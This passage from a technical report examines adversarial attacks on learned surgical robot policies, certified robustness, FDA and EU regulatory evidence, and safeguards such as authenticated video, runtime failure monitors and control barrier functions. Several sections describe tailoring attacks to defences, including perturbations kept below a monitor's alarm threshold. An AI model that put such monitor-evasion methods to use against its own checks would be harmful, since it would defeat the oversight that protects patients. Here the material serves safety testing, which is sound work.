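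Surgical policies can have features that make gradient attacks unreliable. Diffusion Policy generates actions from random noise, and implicit behaviour cloning runs a search to choose each action. Image compression rounds values, which can leave a gradient attack without a usable gradient. AutoAttack was built for classifiers, so a manufacturer can't run it on such a policy and report the score.

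Each defence needs its own attack. If the defence is compression, the test team can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation, then test the result on the real compressor. If the policy's output is partly random, the team can optimise the perturbation over many random draws. Patil and colleagues attacked Diffusion Policy by targeting only the last few denoising steps, which were the most vulnerable and took much less computation to attack than the whole process. If a runtime monitor checks the images or motions, the attack should try to mislead the policy while staying below the monitor's alarm threshold.

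This work takes skill and suits the outside team that looks for gaps in the safety argument, provided the team has full access to the policy, the defences and the weights.

### How a test can give false comfort

A policy may pass a robustness test for reasons that have little to do with safety:

- The attack is broken. As the perturbation budget increases, success should eventually fall to near zero. If the policy still works when the budget allows the image to be replaced entirely, there is probably a mistake in the attack code.
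- The policy ignores the input. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with reworded instructions. Fei and colleagues then left the instruction blank, and on one set of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object, it usually went for the original one. A surgical policy that ignored the instruction to stop would pass the same rewording test.
- The average hides the worst case. The adapted model in Rashid and colleagues' study averaged 38% across the six effects on gallbladder video, more than twice its score under motion blur.
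- The developers trained on the test disturbance. A policy that has practised in smoke from one fog machine may do well in that smoke and badly in smoke from burnt tissue.
- The detector was tested only on large perturbations. An alarm that catches every change at 8/255 may miss one at 2/255 that still moves the needle.

### What a certificate can prove

An attack can show that a network fails, but not that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed where the others failed. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no input change below a certain size can alter the output.

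The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the output. A small adversarial change can shift the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability $p$, then no change shorter than

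$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

With noise of 0.25 and a winning probability of 99%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and the certified radius is

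$$R = 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one of them by 8/255, the length of the change is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 388 \times 0.0314 \approx 12.2$$

This is about 21 times the certified radius of 0.58. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate wouldn't cover a single colour value changing from 0 to full brightness, let alone a drop of blood on the lens. Certifying a radius of 12.2 at the same probability would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the image visible.

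The certificate also takes time to compute. To show with 95% confidence that the winning probability is at least 99%, the network must give the same answer on all 299 noisy copies of an image. At ten images a second, the network must run about 3,000 times a second.

The randomised smoothing certificate is for classifiers, whose answers can be put to a vote. A policy outputs numbers, and averaging them can turn several reasonable actions into a bad one, as averaging demonstrations that pass an obstacle on different sides can give a path into the obstacle. Patil and colleagues tried randomised smoothing on imitation policies and found it of limited use where several different actions are reasonable, as is common in complex tasks.

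A variant uses the median of the noisy outputs instead of a vote, and researchers have applied it to locating objects in images. For one component of a motion command, with the noise and radius above, it would guarantee that the median stays between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the noisy outputs for the unaltered image. If those percentiles were 0.2 mm apart, the guarantee could be useful, at least for very small changes to the image. But it would apply only to a single step, and small permitted errors at every step could still add up over a stitch.

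Other methods, for policies trained by reinforcement learning, guarantee a minimum expected reward over a whole episode against an attacker with a limited budget. Researchers have demonstrated them mostly on video games and simple control problems. The value of a surgical version would depend on how the reward was defined. A policy could keep a high expected reward and still occasionally cut the wrong duct if the reward didn't penalise that error heavily enough.

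## Placing adversarial results in the regulatory file

If the company's tests show that an altered image can make the suturing robot push its needle too deep, the company could report this in the security part of its submission, with its performance tests, or as part of the evidence for a safeguard. Reviewers will judge the result differently in each place, so the company first has to decide what it is claiming.

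### Three claims from similar experiments

A security test is meant to show that an attacker with stated access and knowledge cannot cause serious injury. Its result belongs with the threat model, which describes possible attackers and how they could get in, and with the penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the product. A reviewer would discount the result if the testers had less access or knowledge than the attacker in the threat model. The reviewer should also ask where the testers altered the image, because a change deep inside the policy's software may be impossible for any attacker to make.

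A team can use the same search methods to look for the worst conditions that arise without an attacker. The team can then claim that even the worst lighting or smoke it could find within the operating limits does not cause a dangerous motion. This result belongs with the performance tests and the safety risk analysis.

The photometric attack by Jin and colleagues shows why it can be hard to decide between the two. They trained a small network to alter each image and penalised it for straying from a plausible change in brightness, contrast or gamma (which mostly affects the mid-tones). For contrast, the altered image can be written as

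$$i'_t = k\,i_t + q + s_t$$

Here $k$ stretches or compresses the range of brightness, $q$ shifts it, and $s_t$ is whatever else the network added. The penalty discourages a large $s_t$ but does not rule it out. A faulty lamp could plausibly produce $k$ and $q$, but not an $s_t$ calculated from the policy's weights.

A company could therefore repeat the failed trials with $s_t$ set to zero and with $k$ and $q$ changing no faster than a real lamp's output. If the policy still fails, the company has found a lighting hazard, but if it succeeds, the original failure probably occurs only with an attacker.

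A reviewer would discount the search if the lighting could not occur in an operating room, so the company should measure the range of $k$ and $q$ in recorded operations. Those recordings also show how often bad lighting occurs, which the failure rate from the search does not show because the search deliberately picks bad cases.

The third possible claim is that a safeguard works. An attack lets the team make the policy misbehave on demand and check whether the safeguard prevents injury. This evidence belongs with the tests of risk controls, but it is weak if the attack was easy for that safeguard to handle.

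In debridement, for example, image compression raised ACT's successes under the fixed perturbation from 6 to 8 out of 10, close to the 9 ACT achieved on clean images. But successes rose only from 0 to 3 under the per-image attack and stayed at 0 under the photometric attack. A company that had tested only the fixed perturbation could have reported that compression almost solved the problem.

Evidence about the supervising surgeon can mislead in a similar way. The student observers noticed the per-image attack soonest, after 1.8 seconds on average, and Jin and colleagues attribute this to a visible slowdown in the video. The photometric attack caused no such slowdown, and the students took 5.2 seconds to notice it. An attacker with a faster computer might be able to run the per-image attack without the slowdown.

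### What American law and guidance ask for

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) took effect in March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, have "the ability to connect to the internet" and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. In its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA interprets this broadly enough to include a device whose only connector is a USB or serial port. Keeping a surgical robot off the hospital network would therefore probably not exempt it.

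The manufacturer must have processes that provide "a reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must also supply patches and submit a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale. These duties apply to 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions, but not to a request to run a first human trial, for which the FDA has separate recommendations.

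The duty to patch suits conventional software better than a learned policy. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but removing an adversarial weakness from the policy itself usually means retraining it, and the company then has to repeat its performance tests. In the one attempt to do this with a surgical policy, adversarial training made ACT much worse on clean images, and ACT still succeeded only 3 times in 10 under the fixed perturbation, 2 in 10 under the per-image attack and never under the photometric one.

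The guidance is more specific about attackers, giving as an example the threat-model assumption that "an adversary controls the network with the ability to alter, drop, and replay packets". A company whose video crosses a hospital network would need a good reason to assume a weaker attacker. The example describes the attacker's access but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the policy's weights. The threat model should also include risks from suppliers, manufacturing and maintenance.

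For penetration testing, the FDA wants "tests that focus on discovering and exploiting security vulnerabilities in the product". The report should state the testers' expertise and independence, and the scope, duration, methods and findings of the testing. If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report and explain its decision not to fix any finding. An adversarial test of a policy fits this format well if the scope states whether the testers had the policy's weights and knew about the defences.

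The word "robustness" can cause confusion because the guidance mentions it alongside malformed and unexpected inputs, such as a corrupted video packet that crashes the software. An adversarial image is a valid image, so a company could pass every test of malformed inputs without learning anything about how its policy responds to adversarial images.

The guidance also explains why security and safety reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same fault. A fault that appears only occasionally in normal use may be an acceptable safety risk, but an attacker could find it and trigger it continuously. For the suturing robot, a rare reflection that misleads the policy might be tolerable as an accident, but not if someone can reproduce it at every stitch. The FDA recommends assessing safety and security separately, with a stated method for carrying security risks into the safety assessment.

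Manufacturers should also describe how one attack could harm several patients. With a learned policy, every robot of a given version would normally run the same weights, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the others if their cameras and scenes are similar enough.

The FDA can refuse a device over cybersecurity alone. The agency gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer can't provide adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate.

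One provision of the guidance could let manufacturers rely on adversarial results that no longer apply. The guidance lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for them. Retraining a policy on new demonstrations arguably qualifies, yet it could completely change which images cause failure. Manufacturers should therefore record which set of weights each adversarial result applies to.

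FDA covers AI-specific attacks in a separate draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the guidance's cybersecurity section lists seven risks that submissions for cyber devices should address: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift.

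Model evasion is the threat category that covers adversarial perturbations. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes data poisoning as deliberately adding fake or altered data. For a surgical policy, that could be a few bad demonstrations in a public dataset, and an attack on the video feed would not test for it. Model stealing matters because a stolen copy gives an attacker the weights.

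The list names these threats but doesn't specify attacks. For help specifying them, a company could consult AAMI CR515:2025, which Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes as detailed guidance on threat modelling for machine-learning devices.

Neither the statute nor the cybersecurity guidance sets a success rate that a device must reach under attack. The manufacturer submits its own acceptance criteria and its method of scoring risks.

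### Europe, China and the international standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses adversarial attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". One paragraph covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, while a separate paragraph on attackers requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

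The Act thus treats an adversarial image as a cybersecurity problem and smoke as a robustness problem, which broadly matches the division suggested above for the file. It sets no numerical threshold for either, but calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, so a European label might have to disclose more about adversarial tests than an American one.

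AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must check the device, as it must for a surgical robot. The duties for high-risk AI in such products were due to apply in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. If Parliament and the Council adopt that change, Article 15 would no longer bind device makers by itself, and the Commission would have to introduce similar requirements through the device rules. A company planning a European launch for 2029 should probably prepare evidence of adversarial robustness anyway, because a notified body can ask about foreseeable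 attacks under the existing device regulation.

China's device regulator published review guidelines for AI medical devices in 2022. They treat adversarial testing as one way to evaluate an algorithm, alongside stress tests on rare or unusual cases. They do not set a general pass mark, and the manufacturer has to justify its performance targets for the intended use.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to "select, apply and manage formal methods", which prove that a network's output stays within limits for a defined set of inputs. A company could cite the series to show that it used a recognised method, but not that its result was good enough, because the standards leave the threshold to the user.

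### Choosing an acceptance criterion

None of these texts provides a pass mark, so the company has to propose its own. The simplest would be a fixed success rate, such as the policy completing at least 90% of stitches under attack. Engineers could use this rate to compare versions of the policy, but it has serious flaws as a safety criterion.

The robustness score depends on the attack used in the test, so a weak attack produces a good score. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each stitch has an independent 90% chance of succeeding under attack, an operation with ten attacked stitches has a 65% chance of at least one failed stitch. Like any success rate, the score also doesn't measure how dangerous the failures are.

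Today's policies would also fall far short of 90%. In suturing, the three policies that Jin and colleagues tested completed none of 120 stitches under the per-image and photometric attacks. A regulator that required 90% would effectively ban these policies, whatever safeguards surrounded them.

A limit on harmful motion is closer to what matters to the patient. The company might require that the needle never go deeper than 3 mm under any tested attack. A robot that stops would normally pass, though the company would need a separate criterion for stopping with the needle halfway through tissue. If the needle stayed within the limit in 59 independent stitches under a given attack, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the attack pushes the needle past the limit less than 5% of the time.

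That 5% would not be enough on its own, since a better attack might succeed every time. The bound is much more convincing when a mechanism outside the policy enforces it, because the reviewer can then examine how the mechanism works and use the results from the attacked stitches to check it.

The third option is to require that no unmitigated path leads from an attacker to serious harm. The company traces each path, such as one from a service port to an altered image to a needle in the back wall, and shows that an effective control blocks it. The company therefore doesn't have to invent a probability of attack, for which no data exist. But it may overlook a path, and a lenient author could call a path "mitigated" because the manual contains a warning. To prevent this, the company could require at least one control on each path that depends neither on the policy nor on the surgeon noticing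 in time.

For attacks, I would be inclined to trust the path criterion most, with a bound on motion to test each control.

 A fixed success rate makes more sense for smoke and poor lighting, because the company can estimate how often they occur.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

How much of this work a company should do depends partly on whether anyone could carry out such an attack. Some participants in Innolitics' *10x Coffee Talk* (2025), a discussion among staff at a regulatory and software consultancy, thought AI-specific attacks on devices were overstated or theoretical. Jin and colleagues describe their own study as theoretical because it assumes white-box access.

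The sceptics have a good case, because a white-box attacker must obtain the weights, reach the live video and alter it during an operation, with staff in the room. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause harm, such as interfering with the commands to the arm. A company can also authenticate the video, so that the receiving computer can check that each image came from the camera unchanged. If an altered image fails this check, its design doesn't matter. Authentication would also avoid the loss of ordinary performance that adversarial training caused.

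Jin and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to the trend towards openly released policies. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, employees and suppliers may have them, and a maintenance engineer may have access to the cart.

Authentication also has limits. The FDA notes that it depends on keeping the cryptographic keys secret and on the integrity of the devices that hold them. It protects an image only after the camera system signs it, so it can't detect earlier tampering inside the camera. A genuine image of a badly lit wound will also pass authentication.

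The strongest reason to go beyond securing the link is that the policies may fail under near-ordinary lighting. In suturing, the photometric images for ACT and Diffusion Policy scored 0.94 to 0.95 on structural similarity, about the same as images with random noise. With the noise, ACT completed 5 of 10 stitches and Diffusion Policy completed 7, but neither completed any under the photometric attack. The failures therefore did not require a large visible change, but the evidence is incomplete because the study lacks a control with ordinary lighting changes.

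Which side is right depends on the system:

| System | Does a secure video link remove the problem? | What the company should still test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and policy in one locked cart, private weights | Mostly, for outside attackers | Maintenance access, software updates and the worst lighting |
| Video sent to a hospital server | Only between the camera and the server | An attacker who controls the server or has the keys |
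| Remote surgery, policy beside the patient | Yes for the remote link, if the policy's images never cross it | Whether a surgeon with delayed or altered video can still supervise |
| Remote surgery, policy at the far end | Only while the keys and both computers are secure | A white-box attack on the images, and loss of the link |
| Any of these, built on a public model | No more than it otherwise would | Attacks prepared on the public model |

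The two remote designs need separate rows because the Berkeley and KTH study assumed that the attacker altered video on the network. A company can avoid that attack by running the policy on a computer beside the patient and feeding it images directly from the camera. The distant surgeon still depends on the network, so an attacker could weaken supervision without altering the policy's input.

The sceptics are largely right about outside attackers in the case of the locked cart, and a company could reasonably spend more on testing lighting than on testing elaborate attacks. Their argument is much weaker for a policy that receives images through a hospital server or a public network. The company still has to test every design under the worst lighting, because a secure link has no effect on lighting.

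### A sample entry for the suturing robot

The company might write its entry for an attack on the video as follows. The numbers are invented, and the entry assumes a separate depth limit that can stop the needle without using the camera.

- Claim: an attacker who alters the video cannot make the robot drive the needle into the back wall of the bowel.
- Threat assumption: the attacker has the policy's weights and can change any image between the camera and the policy's computer. The attacker cannot change the joint readings, the commands to the arm or the depth limit, which runs on a separate computer with no connection to the video.
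- Test: an outside team with full access to the design searched for the worst attacks on recorded images and in simulation. It took one fixed perturbation and one photometric attack to ex vivo pig bowel, with random lighting changes and clear images as controls. Each of the four conditions had 60 stitches, each in bowel from a different animal, and nobody corrected the robot.
- Result: in the first round, the needle touched the back wall once under the photometric attack, because the joint readings placed it 1 mm shallower than it was. The company lowered the depth limit from 3 mm to 2 mm. The team searched again for attacks and repeated all 240 stitches, with no contact. The robot completed 57 of 60 stitches on clear images, 52 with random lighting, 41 under the fixed perturbation and 9 under the photometric attack.
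- Residual risk: an attacker can still spoil most stitches, and the surgeon may have to withdraw the needle and leave an extra puncture. The attack requires someone to open the cart or use its service port. A stronger attack may exist, and the tests did not cover false joint readings.
- Labelling: the hospital must not connect other equipment between the camera and the cart, and must keep the service port locked. If the depth limit stops the needle twice in one operation, the surgeon finishes by hand and the hospital sends the log to the company.

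The company would also need to test whether users follow the label, since a surgeon may not count how often the robot has stopped. The FDA recommends that companies consider including any security task they assign to users in usability testing.

A reviewer should spend more time on the threat assumption than on the 60 stitches. With no contact in 60 stitches, the company can rule out a contact rate above about 5% for each attack, but 5% would be far too high an injury rate in routine use. The claim depends mainly on the depth limit being accurate and on the attacker being unable to tamper with it. If the limit ran on the same computer as the policy, someone who took over that computer could disable it, and the entry would no longer support the claim.

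The difference between 52 and 9 completed stitches suggests that ordinary lighting changes are much less dangerous to this policy than deliberate ones. But random changes can miss the worst case, so the company would still have to repeat the photometric attack without the remainder $s_t$ and file the result with its performance tests.

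## Building in safeguards and deciding how much they count

In that sample entry, the attack spoiled most of the stitches, and only the depth limit kept the needle out of the back wall. A manufacturer can add other safeguards along the path from the camera to the surgeon. Each handles only some faults, so a reviewer should credit it only for those the manufacturer has tested it on.

### Authenticated video

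To authenticate video, the camera unit and the computer running the policy share a secret key. For every frame, the camera unit uses the key to calculate a short code from the image data, a frame number and the time, and sends the code with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes differ. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and an attacker without the key can't work out the new one. The frame number and time also let the computer detect replayed footage and late frames.

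This catches any change made between the two ends, however the attacker designed it. It misses tampering inside the camera, and it doesn't help with a genuine image of smoke or an unusually thin bowel wall. An attacker can also corrupt frames so that the computer rejects them. The robot then stops instead of steering wrongly, which is usually better but can be dangerous in the middle of a stitch.

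Jin and colleagues tried compression and adversarial training against their attacks, but they did not try video authentication. A company that wants regulators to give it credit for authentication could have testers with access to the video cable alter single pixels, replay a minute of earlier video, and swap or delay frames. None of the tampered frames should reach the policy. The company should also report how much delay the check adds and how often a loose connector stops the robot.

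### Checks for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor can look for images unlike those in the training data, or for motions that don't have their usual effect.

In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of a Diffusion Policy separately on the same simulated demonstrations. The copies tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so strong disagreement can trigger a return to manual control. The method readily detected a bad camera angle. But when the simulated needle fell at step 8, the alarm came only at step 30, probably because the phantom or the robot's arm mostly hid the needle and the image hardly changed. The team let the policy continue after each alarm, so the experiment didn't test the return to manual control.

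Disagreement between copies is also an unreliable sign of error. Two copies may choose different sides of an obstacle when either side is safe, or make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a monitor that tracks how the scene changes over a short window. A fixed network reduces each image to a compact set of features. A second network, trained only on successful demonstrations, learns which features normally follow from the recent images and the robot's commands. The monitor scores how far the latest image departs from that pattern and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

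The team sets the threshold without any examples of failure. It runs the policy successfully $N$ times, notes the highest score in each run and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most $\beta$, the threshold is the peak at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 39 runs and $\beta$ = 5%, this is the 38th, or second highest. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, provided it resembles the earlier ones. A hospital with a different lamp may break that condition. The guarantee also says nothing about missed failures, which matter more to the patient.

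Huang and colleagues measured how often the monitor missed failures on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a da Vinci Research Kit. The ACT policies produced 90 of the failures naturally, and the team induced the other 230, for example by freezing the camera or adding blood to the image. With the wrist camera, the monitor detected 95.6% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Across four training runs from different random starts, it averaged 93.4% detection and a 4.7% false alarm rate, so a company should test the exact version it sells. If those false alarm rates applied to each stitch independently, between 22% and 38% of ten-stitch operations would have at least one false alarm, and surgeons might soon start to ignore the alarms.

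On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second would travel almost a centimetre in that time. The monitor could therefore stop a robot from continuing with a dropped needle, but it would often be too late to keep a moving needle out of a vessel. The tests also used a wrist camera, which a clinical robot may not have.

Several monitors may do better than one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that, in general-purpose robots, combining detectors for inconsistent motions with detectors for lack of progress led to earlier and more reliable intervention than any single detector. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) describes software for surgical debridement that checks whether each step achieved its result and retries it if not. For example, if the strand holding a piece of tissue is still attached, the robot cuts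 again. Retrying is useful on a phantom, but a limit on repeated cuts would be sensible in a patient.

A company should get credit for a monitor only if it has tested the monitor on dangerous errors made by its own policy, including errors caused by attacks designed to keep the monitor's score below the alarm threshold. The company should report the share of errors detected and how far the instrument travelled before each alarm.

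### Limits on speed, energy and force

Motion limits act after the policy has chosen its command, so they can work regardless of what caused a mistake. The simplest are a maximum speed and a box the instrument may not leave. In the attack trials by Jin and colleagues, ACT and π0 tended to fail with an abrupt overshoot, which a speed limit might have reduced. Diffusion Policy moved smoothly while its errors accumulated, so a speed limit would probably not have helped.

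FDA's closed-loop guidance suggests limits on the energy a device delivers, the total over time and the rate of change. A surgical robot could apply these limits to cautery. In the rabbit operations that Yee and colleagues reported, the policy switched on the current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per completed operation, with the cutting jaw closed in all 108 recorded samples. A company could enforce that pattern with a separate circuit that blocks the current whenever the jaw is open.

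Force is harder to limit because a small sterile instrument has little room for a sensor, and friction in the cables distorts force estimates made from the motors. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) converts a maximum force into a limit on position by assuming how the surroundings deform. If the tissue is assumed to push back with 0.5 newtons per millimetre of indentation and the limit is 1 newton, the software allows 2 mm. If scarring has made the tissue twice as stiff, the same 2 mm produces 2 newtons.

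### Protected zones and control barrier functions

A protected zone is a region the instrument may not enter. Stopping abruptly at its edge can jerk the instrument, so many designs slow it as it approaches. Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018), in *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots*, limited only the speed towards the boundary and left sideways motion free.

A control barrier function expresses this idea mathematically. An engineer defines a safety function $h$ that is positive where the instrument is safe and zero at the boundary. The software then enforces

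$$h \ge 0, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The positive constant $\alpha$ sets how late the instrument may brake. At each moment, the software replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that satisfies the rule. If the original command already satisfies the rule, the software leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the tip is moving straight towards a vessel $x$ millimetres away, and the company wants to keep 2 mm of clearance. Then $h = x - 2$. If the tip approaches at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at the same rate, so $dh/dt = -v$ and the rule becomes

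$$v \le \alpha(x-2)$$

Now let the policy wrongly command 10 mm per second towards the vessel, with $\alpha$ set to 1 per second:

| Distance to the vessel | $h$ | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm/s |
| 7 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm/s |

Starting from 12 mm, the tip is about 2.5 mm from the vessel after three seconds, and it never gets closer than 2 mm. If $\alpha$ were 5, the tip could keep its full speed until it was 4 mm away and would then have to brake much harder. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, found the same trade-off in simulated tumour removal. They put faulty points on the cutting path inside the margin around a tumour, and the filter kept the tool out of that margin in all three scenarios. A larger $\alpha$ made the robot less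 cautious, but they warn that too large a value can break the guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the arm follows its corrected commands closely, a safe command exists, and the software has the correct location of the protected tissue. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) likewise notes that such filters work when their model and feasibility assumptions hold. Locating the tissue is the hardest condition to meet when the tissue is soft. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues gave their simulated robot the size and position of each tumour in advance.

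If the vessel has moved 3 mm closer since the software located it, the tip will be 1 mm inside the vessel when the software calculates that 2 mm remain. The logged values of $h$ will still all be zero or above. A wider margin can cover this error, but a margin of 5 mm might block the operation.

Tracking the tissue helps if the tracking is accurate. When the vessel moves towards the tip at speed $w$, the rule becomes

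$$v \le \alpha h - w$$

With $h$ at 1 mm, $\alpha$ at 1 per second and $w$ at 3 mm per second, $v$ can be at most −2 mm per second, so the robot has to retreat at 2 mm per second or faster. If the needle is already through the bowel wall, retreating that fast may tear the wall and leave the robot with no safe command.

Experiments on physical robots are encouraging within these assumptions. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018) reports that the robot respected its constraints throughout the experiment, but identifies calibration accuracy as a major concern. In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter around learned policies in simulation and on a da Vinci Research Kit, and report a near-zero violation rate with high task success. A second constraint kept the instrument close to states in the demonstrations, where their learned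 model of the arm was accurate. The filter's state contains only the instrument's position and orientation, so information about moving tissue would have to come from elsewhere.

Empleo and colleagues placed an egg-shaped safe region around the suture by hand. Their simulator couldn't run the filter live, so they applied it to a recorded motion. None of these studies reports a test around a vessel in a breathing patient.

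To earn credit for a protected zone, a company could command the robot to move instruments towards it at full speed from many starting points, while a phantom moves as tissue does during breathing. It should use worn instruments and measure their true distance from the zone with a separate tracker, since the robot's own readings may contain the same error that makes the safeguard fail.

### Stopping and handing back control

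When a safeguard detects a fault it can't correct, the robot has to stop. *RoboAssist* (2026), which describes a humanoid assistant for surgeons, uses a separate supervisor that monitors the robot's own joint and body sensors. Once triggered, the supervisor ends the current action and blocks further motion until someone explicitly restarts the robot, even if the signal returns to normal. The supervisor doesn't depend on the image, but it will miss a smooth motion towards the wrong tissue if the joint readings look normal.

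The instrument also keeps moving after a stop is triggered. At 10 mm per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1 mm of travel before the brakes act. The company should test the stop at every stage of the stitch and measure both the extra travel and the pull on the tissue. For a needle halfway through the bowel, a gentle hold that yields as the tissue moves might be safer than locked joints, but the company would have to show this.

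The surgeon then has to take over. The FDA's closed-loop guidance says that a fallback mode shouldn't hinder this, and that the device should indicate why the mode changed and what state the device is in. The manufacturer should verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. For the suturing robot, those tasks would include removing or finishing a half-placed stitch without further injury.

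Handing control to the policy also requires a check. Yee and colleagues compared six measurements of the starting state with the range in their demonstrations. In two of the three completed rabbit operations, only four of the six were within range, and the policy still succeeded. Perhaps the range was too narrow, but a company that lists such a check as a safeguard should state whether an out-of-range measurement prevents the software from starting.

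### Will the surgeon catch the error?

A company might argue that a surgeon is watching and will stop whatever the other safeguards miss. This depends on the speed of the error and the space around the instrument. If the instrument is $c$ millimetres from tissue it must not touch, and the surgeon needs $t$ seconds to respond, the unintended motion has to stay below

$$v = \frac{c}{t}$$

With 2 mm of clearance and 1.8 seconds to notice, the speed limit for the arm is about 1.1 mm per second. With 6.3 seconds to notice, it is about 0.3 mm per second. The two times are the shortest and longest averages from the student test by Jin and colleagues. The calculation leaves out the time the arm takes to stop, and a limit based on averages would be too high for many individual responses.

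A needle slowed to 0.3 mm per second would take more than a minute to travel 20 mm. A company could reserve such low speeds for the last few millimetres near protected tissue, where they would also give the surgeon some time to react if the protected zone was in the wrong place.

The students who watched the two attacks that did not visibly slow the video tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the task board or missed its grasp. They were reacting to a consequence of the error, and in surgery the first visible consequence may be an injury to the patient.

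The claim is stronger for slow or reversible errors. A surgeon can usually deal with a tangled thread or a robot that keeps missing the needle, but the task can still fail with help. *AGRO-SUVIDE* reports that, in 20 debridement runs of three fragments each, allowing one human intervention raised complete success from 15% to 30% for one comparison system and from 0% to 10% for another. These figures measure completion, so they don't show how often a person prevented damage.

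Surgeons may also defer to the robot when it is wrong. Agler says this tendency, called automation bias, is well documented across healthcare AI. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A surgeon watching a robot's needle may not have the time to reconsider that a radiologist reading a mammogram has.

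The FDA's guidance treats complacency as a separate problem, in which people monitor a system less closely because they expect few errors. A better policy could therefore be harder to supervise. A regular task, like the surgeon's key presses in the rabbit operations, might keep a supervisor involved, but the supervisor could also start doing it out of habit.

Evidence on taking back control from automation comes mostly from driving. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found that average take-over times ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds, depending on the situation. Drivers who held a phone or another device took longer. A surgeon with both hands on the controllers should respond faster than a driver holding a phone, but has far less room for error.

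A fair test would put practising surgeons at the real console for long sessions in which errors are rare, unannounced and sometimes subtle. The company could then report the share of errors the surgeons missed and how far the instrument travelled during the slowest responses. Until it does this, I would give supervision little credit for preventing fast errors near protected tissue.

### When failure rates multiply

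It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the safeguards. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous motion in 1 of 100 stitches, a monitor misses 1 in 20 of these, and the surgeon misses 1 in 10. The product is 1 injury in 20,000 stitches. For two safeguards $A$ and $B$, however, the correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

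The last term is the chance that $B$ misses an error that $A$ has already missed. It equals $B$'s ordinary miss rate only if $A$ and $B$ miss errors independently.

Suppose those miss rates come from clear images, but a fifth of the dangerous motions happen in smoke, where the monitor and the surgeon each miss half. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, the injury rate is

$$0.01 \times (0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.00054$$

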